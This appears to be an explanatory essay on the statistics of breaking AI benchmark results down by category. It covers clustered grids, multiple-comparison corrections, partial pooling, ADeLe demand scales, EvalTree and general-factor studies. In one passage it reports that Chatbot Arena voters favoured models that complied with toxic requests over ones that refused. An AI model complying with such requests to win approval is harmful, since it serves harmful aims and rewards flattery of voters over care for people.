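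Repeated attempts at the same items help only by averaging out a model's inconsistency on each one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an invented example in which taking ten answers to each of 198 questions, instead of one, would lower the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In a NIST comparison from BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about a table of penguins and on judging logical arguments. The models were less consistent on individual logic questions, so repetition would help more there. Scores varied more between the penguin questions, so writing more of those would be more useful. BDH-CQ returned identical answers to repeated identical requests on ARC-AGI-1, so repeats of that kind would add nothing.

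### Thirty grids from ten tasks

Each ConceptARC concept has 10 tasks with three test grids each. These 30 grids are not 30 independent items, because BDH-CQ's errors cluster by task. It solved no grids in 13 of the 160 tasks, one in 15, two in 37 and all three in 95.

The standard correction for grids clustered by task is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of grids per task and ρ is the correlation between results on grids from the same task. BDH-CQ's results imply a ρ of about 0.37 and a design effect of 1.74, so 30 grids give about as much information as 17 independent ones. BDH-CQ solved 12 of the 30 Order grids. Treating the grids as independent gives an interval of 25% to 58%, and correcting for clustering widens it to about 21% to 63%.

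Clusters can matter much more on other benchmarks. Accounting for shared passages tripled the standard errors Miller calculated for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. But Bowyer and colleagues found Miller's correction unreliable when there were few clusters. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave accurate intervals at every size they tested. For ten tasks, the simplest safe choice is to count tasks, as the table above does.

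The order of the categories also depends on whether we count tasks or grids. Copy has 2 of 10 tasks solved, which ties it for last place, while Move to Boundary has 5 of 10. Counting grids puts Copy slightly ahead of Move to Boundary, with 20 of 30 solved compared to 19 of 30.

### The worst of sixteen

Naming a model's weakest category adds a bias of its own. Suppose BDH-CQ were equally good at all 16 concepts, with a true accuracy of 59.4% on each. With ten tasks per concept, the lowest of the 16 scores would average about 32% and the highest about 85%. A report listing the "best" and "worst" operations would then show, on average, a 53-point gap due entirely to chance.

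The observed gap is 70 points, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. In a chi-square test on all 16 counts, differences this large would occur about 1.4% of the time if the concepts were equally hard. That is reasonable evidence that some concepts are harder than others, but it doesn't identify which. The second run with meaningless names also gave 2/10 for Copy and Order, but it used the same tasks, so it adds no evidence about other tasks.

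An analyst who compares every pair of concepts makes 120 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about six would look significant even if no real differences existed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.04%. The gap between 9/10 and 2/10 has a p-value of 0.5%, so it doesn't pass. If the team had named that one pair in advance, the 5% threshold would have applied and the gap would have passed.

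Bonferroni is strict, especially when comparisons share items. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 5%/m, and counts that result and all those before it as findings. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies this method to its main tests and labels the rest, including separate analyses of individual benchmarks, as exploratory. That division suits breakdowns because many begin as a search for something interesting.

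### Pulling small categories towards the mean

Partial pooling deals with the same problem by adjusting the estimates. A score of 2/10 is partly a sign of weakness and partly bad luck, so the best guess for new tasks lies between 20% and the overall mean. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the formula:

```
pooled estimate  =  mean + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] · (observed − mean)
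```

Here τ² is the variance of the true accuracies across categories, and σ² is the variance that chance adds to each measured score. For BDH-CQ's Order score, using the same σ² for every concept:

1. The mean is 95/160, or 59.4%.
2. The chance variance σ² is 0.594 × 0.406 / 10 = 0.0241.
3. The 16 measured scores have a variance of 0.0473. Subtracting 0.0241 leaves 0.0232 for τ².
4. The weight on the observed score is 0.0232 / 0.0473 = 0.49.
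5. The pooled estimate is 59.4 + 0.49 × (20 − 59.4), or about 40%.

The formula raises Order from 20% to 40% and lowers the concepts at 90% to 74%. Order's approximate 95% range is 19% to 61%, which is too narrow because the calculation treats τ² as known. With 100 tasks and the same measured score of 20%, the weight would be 0.91 and the estimate about 24%. Larger categories, such as those in ConceptARC-100, therefore need little adjustment.

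*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) proves that this helps, assuming that the true accuracies follow a normal distribution. A weight w on the observed score gives an average squared error of w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ². With the weight from the formula, the error is wσ², which is always below the raw score's σ². For BDH-CQ, the error falls by about half. A beta-binomial model fits counts of right and wrong answers better, and *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses one to reduce the noise from tasks with few questions.

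Pooling improves estimates on average across categories, but it can hide the exceptions that a breakdown is meant to find. If a model completely lacks one operation, pooling makes its result in that category look more ordinary than it is. A low pooled estimate is a good reason to suspect a missing operation, but an ordinary estimate from ten tasks doesn't rule one out.

### A search with a control

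Engdahl and colleagues also looked for surface features that predict which tasks BDH-CQ solves. They sorted the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks in 39 ways by grid size, number of colours, number of objects and number of demonstrations. With 39 groupings, about two should pass a 5% threshold by chance. The team therefore compared the results with a permutation baseline, obtained by running the same search after shuffling which tasks counted as solved.

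Nine of the 39 groupings exceeded the baseline on the public tasks, but some of them may divide tasks by the same feature in different ways, so they may not be nine separate discoveries. The team then tried 38 groupings on 400 generated tasks designed to match the public set's measured properties, and none exceeded the baseline. Grid size was the strongest single feature, but its pseudo-R², which measures how well it predicts success on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.072 on the public tasks and 0.010 on the generated ones. Relying on the public set alone could have led someone to overstate how much large grids explain BDH-CQ's failures.

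The same analysis found much larger differences between operations. The team had GPT-5.6 write 1,131 tasks for 16 operations, 48 to 87 for each. BDH-CQ solved 68.6% of the flood-fill tasks (interval 55–80%) and 2.9% of the gravity and stacking tasks (1–10%), a spread of 65.7 points. When the team shuffled the results 20,000 times, 95% of the shuffles had a spread of 27 points or less, and none reached 65.7.

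Chance can't explain that spread, but the way GPT-5.6 wrote the tasks might. Hand-written tasks for some of the same operations gave these results, in per cent:

| Operation | Written by GPT-5.6 | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 2.9 | 80–100 |
| Counting | 18.6 | 85–95 |
| Overlaying touching panels | 10.4 | 7.5 |

Only the difficulty with panels appears in both results. More tasks from the same author would have narrowed the interval around 2.9% without bringing it closer to the hand-written result. After a few dozen tasks, a second author or generator may help more than another hundred tasks from the first.

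### What a table by category should report

Error bars are still uncommon. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Official guidance is recent. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide with a section on analysing and reporting results.

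Miller suggests printing the number of questions, the number of clusters and the standard error with each score, and adding a second table of paired differences between models. For a breakdown by operation, a sound table would contain:

- the count of solved items, such as 2 of 10, along with the scoring rule and the number of independent tasks behind it;
- a 95% interval and the method used to calculate it, which for small categories should be Wilson or Bayesian;
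- paired differences with their own intervals, if the table compares models;
- the number of categories and groupings the analysts tried, which of them they chose in advance, and any correction they applied;
- raw scores beside any pooled estimates;
- who or what wrote the items, and whether the model may have trained on them.

The minimum category size for reporting a percentage is a matter of judgement. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would exclude every ConceptARC concept if each task counts as one item. However, the Wilson interval for ten tasks is wide enough for readers to see that the score is imprecise. Printing the count with its interval seems more useful than leaving the row blank, provided that nobody ranks the rows.

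## Does a breakdown predict or help to fix anything that the total does not?

A breakdown is worth making if it is better than the total at forecasting which new items a model will get right or at showing developers what to repair. A category score may do neither, even if it comes from a thousand items and has a narrow interval. For example, a system might score 64% overall, with 25% on counting and 90% on reflection. Someone who knows only the total would expect it to solve 64% of a new set of counting items. The breakdown is the better predictor if the system solves about 25% of them, but if it solves 64%, the counting score described only the old items.

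### Rating how much an item demands

The largest forecasting test uses graded demands instead of yes-or-no labels. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5 and above for one kind of demand. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes. A nineteenth number is the chance that a guess will fail. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 text items from 20 benchmarks, which form a collection called ADeLe, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

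To measure a model's ability on one scale, the team plots the share of items it solves at each level. At level 4 of natural-science knowledge, for example, they use only items on which no other demand is above 4. They then fit a curve of this form:

```
share solved at level d  =  1 / (1 + e^(s·(d − a)))
```

Here s sets how steeply the curve falls, and the ability a is the level at which the model solves half the items. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 on natural-science knowledge. If s were 1, it would solve 79% of items at level 3 and 33% at level 5. Its overall accuracy on the roughly 3,800 items in this plot was 62%. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 items would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because the share solved at each level wouldn't change.

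An ability score therefore depends much less on the mix of easy and hard items than an ordinary category score does. But it doesn't fully isolate one demand, because an item at level 4 for natural science may also be at level 4 for logic, and a model could fail it for either reason.

### How good are the forecasts?

The team trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, the best of which was OpenAI's o1. Each predictor uses an item's 19 ratings to estimate the probability that the model will solve it. Two other kinds of predictor use the question's text instead. The table shows AUROC, the probability that a solved item gets a higher estimate than a failed one. For the last two columns, the team withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks from training. The rows for partial sets of ratings and for a single difficulty rating come from the supplement to the version published in *Nature*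 (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One rating of difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Unusualness, length and guessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Full text, read by a fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
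| The six most useful ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| All 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |

(The captions in the supplement seem to swap new tasks and new benchmarks for the difficulty rating. The table follows the ADeLe scores that those captions quote for comparison.)

The average does no better than chance because it gives every item the same forecast, so beating it is easy. A better comparison is the single rating of difficulty, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o gave each question. The 19 ratings combined beat the single rating by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks. For two of the six reasoning models, the single rating did slightly better on new benchmarks than the 19 combined.

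The first column probably overstates how well the detailed ratings predict, because a predictor can learn there which benchmark an item seems to come from, and a model's accuracy differs between benchmarks. This effect can be large, since the word vectors fall from 0.805 to slightly worse than guessing. The 19 ratings fall much less, so they contain information that carries over. But on familiar tasks, three ratings that describe no ability reach 0.742.

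Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports that the project's forecasts are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts were right. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.826.

None of the predictors in the table uses a model's ability profile. They learn directly from the model's past results which ratings go with failure. The team tested the profile separately, with a formula that subtracts each demand from the matching ability, converts each difference into a probability, and averages the probabilities, giving extra weight to low values. In an example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model has more than enough ability on three scales but falls two levels short on the second, so it will probably fail.

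With its best setting, this formula reached an AUROC of 0.757, only a little above the 0.729 from a single difficulty rating. But it needs no further training and, unlike a difficulty rating, it gives a reason for each forecast.

In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) used 16 of the scales to choose a small sample of items that predicts a model's total. They grouped items with similar demands and tested models on one item from each group. On a collection of 28,659 items, a sample of about 71 missed the true total by 3.2 points on average, compared with 4.2 for a random sample. With 2% of the items, both methods missed by 1.4 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, a 1% sample missed by 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for a random one. The ratings help estimate the total when an evaluator can run only a few dozen items, but using them this way doesn't diagnose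 a model's weaknesses.

### From weak skills to training data

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, tested whether a breakdown can guide a repair. Their method sorts a benchmark's items into a tree of skills in four steps:

1. A language model reads each item and its solution and writes a short phrase naming the skill required.
2. Software converts each phrase into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
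3. A clustering program divides the items into between two and ten groups, then divides each group again, and so on down to single items.
4. Working upwards, a language model describes each group by summarising the descriptions below it.

Each node (a point in the tree) then has its own accuracy. On the MATH benchmark, for example, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

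To find weaknesses, the method starts at the top and tests whether accuracy at each node is significantly below a user-set threshold. It lists a node as weak only if accuracy is also significantly below the threshold in every branch directly below it that has at least 20 items. This keeps "algebra" off the list when only abstract algebra is the problem.

A node needs only five items to qualify. With a threshold of 50%, a model whose true accuracy is exactly 50% will fail all five about 3% of the time, and that result would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Among 300 such nodes, about nine would look weak by chance. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests and leave any adjustment to the choice of threshold.

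EvalTree built its tree from 4,000 MATH problems, then placed another 1,000 in it to test the weaknesses it had found. Accuracy on the new problems under weak nodes was generally below the threshold for calling a node weak, as it should be if the tree predicts weaknesses. The paper also compared EvalTree with TextDiff, which gives a language model 50 failed and 50 solved problems and has it name the weaknesses. For Llama 3.1 8B, TextDiff listed matrices as a weakness, although the model solved 60% of the new problems on them. EvalTree listed polynomial equations with complex roots, and the model solved 17% of the new problems on those.

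The true weaknesses of real models are unknown, so the team also invented results for an imaginary model. In one version, it solved 70% of ordinary items but only 14% of those requiring one of ten chosen skills. EvalTree recovered the planted weaknesses better than TextDiff and another rival, QualEval, for most list lengths.

To repair the models' weaknesses, the team had GPT-4o mini write new training problems and solutions. Its instructions named either the benchmark's general subject or a weakness picked at random from one method's list. Every method produced the same amount of data. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B for MATH and a DeepSeek coding model for DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

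On both benchmarks, training guided by the weaknesses EvalTree found led to the largest improvement on held-out items. The gain on MATH was 2.5 times the gain from general instructions, though the ratio could be this large even if both gains were small. Training on EvalTree's data also worked slightly better than training on problems taken from the benchmark itself.

Specific instructions might produce more varied problems than general ones, whether or not they name real weaknesses. The comparison with TextDiff and QualEval is partial evidence against this, because their instructions were also specific but worked less well. A stronger control would use skills picked at random from EvalTree's tree, including some the model was already good at. Comparing the gains on the targeted skills with the gains on other skills would also help.

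A weak category can also reveal a fault in the benchmark. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. In a category about sensitive communication, the small model Zephyr-7B ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the prompts there were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. The overall ranking did not show this problem, and more training would have been the wrong way to fix it.

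### Do models differ in only one way?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common a general factor. If one factor also explains most differences between language models, the model with the higher total will usually lead in most categories, and a breakdown will help little in choosing between two models.

A lot of evidence supports a general factor in benchmark scores. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), studied 591 models on 12 tests and found that the scores were positively correlated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that their average correlation was 0.73 and that the general factor explained 65.6% of the variance.

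Later studies report larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variance to one factor, using 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds a share of 79.4% among frontier models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) finds 95% on cybersecurity tasks alone, but with only ten models.

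These shares depend on which models and tests the researchers include. Scores on different tests will correlate strongly in a sample that runs from tiny models to the best available, because the best models beat the tiny ones at nearly everything. An earlier study of 29 models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors instead of one, which Burnell and colleagues interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Zhou and colleagues avoid this dependence by calculating each model's abilities from its own answers. However, the 79.4% comes from frontier models, so a wide range of quality can't fully explain it.

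Even if the general factor explains 79.4% of the variance in models' scores on a benchmark, the remaining differences can matter. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard deviation of what remains is √0.206 × 15, or about 7 points, so two models with the same general ability could easily be several points apart.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability number, which predicts its benchmark scores well, but warns that one number can't fully describe a model. It cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

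### Weaknesses that every model shares

A general factor describes how models differ from one another. It can't show what they all do badly, as these invented accuracies illustrate:

| | Reflection | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Model E | 90% | 30% |
| Model F | 80% | 20% |
| Model G | 70% | 10% |

The two columns have a correlation of exactly 1, so a single factor explains all the differences between the models. But every model scores 60 points lower on counting than on the other test. A factor analysis of correlations can't detect this gap because it first subtracts each test's average, here 80% and 20%. Real models also share weaknesses. Seven of the eight reasoning models tested on ConceptARC-100 had the same three weakest concepts.

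Counting items may simply be harder, in which case a difficulty rating would be enough to forecast the failures. ADeLe's results on new benchmarks give this view some support. A difficulty rating is much less useful for fixing the failures, because a developer also needs to know what the new training tasks should be about.

### Do categories based on operations pass these tests?

ADeLe's scales are mostly broad abilities and fields of knowledge, while EvalTree's nodes for mathematics mix subjects with specific procedures. Other skill labels have been useful in practice. Sending each item to the model with the best record on the skills that item required raised accuracy by about 3%. On MATH, solved examples that used the same skill as the problem helped GPT-4 more than examples from the same topic.

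Forecasts for operations in grid puzzles have been much less reliable. Ingram and Merritt's categories correctly predicted that ViTARC would have most trouble with iteration and packing, but not how the other categories would rank in difficulty. BDH-CQ's score on the gravity tasks that GPT-5.6 wrote would have been a very poor predictor of its score on the hand-written ones.

In a rough comparison using the old and new ConceptARC tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's old scores on individual concepts predicted its new ones almost no better than its old total did. The comparison covers five concepts: Same and Different, Count, Order, Center and Complete Shape. Using each concept's old score as the forecast gives an average error of 33 points, and so does using the old total of 86.7% for every concept. Subtracting the overall drop in accuracy from both forecasts reduces the error to 22 points for the concept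 scores and 23 for the total. These five concepts aren't a random selection, and the new tasks differ from the old in how the solver has to draw some answers. Order was weak in both sets, so some operation scores carry over better than others.

The most specific diagnosis of what to fix is that Joffe and Eliasmith's solver lacks a reflection action, but they didn't add one and measure the result. For neural networks, a researcher could use the ConceptARC-100 generator to run an experiment like EvalTree's, training one copy of a model on new Order tasks, a second on the same number of tasks from a randomly chosen concept, and a third on a mixture of all 16 concepts. If the first copy improved most on ordering tasks written by someone else, knowing the operation would have helped to fix the model. If all three improved equally, the benefit would have come from general practice with grids.
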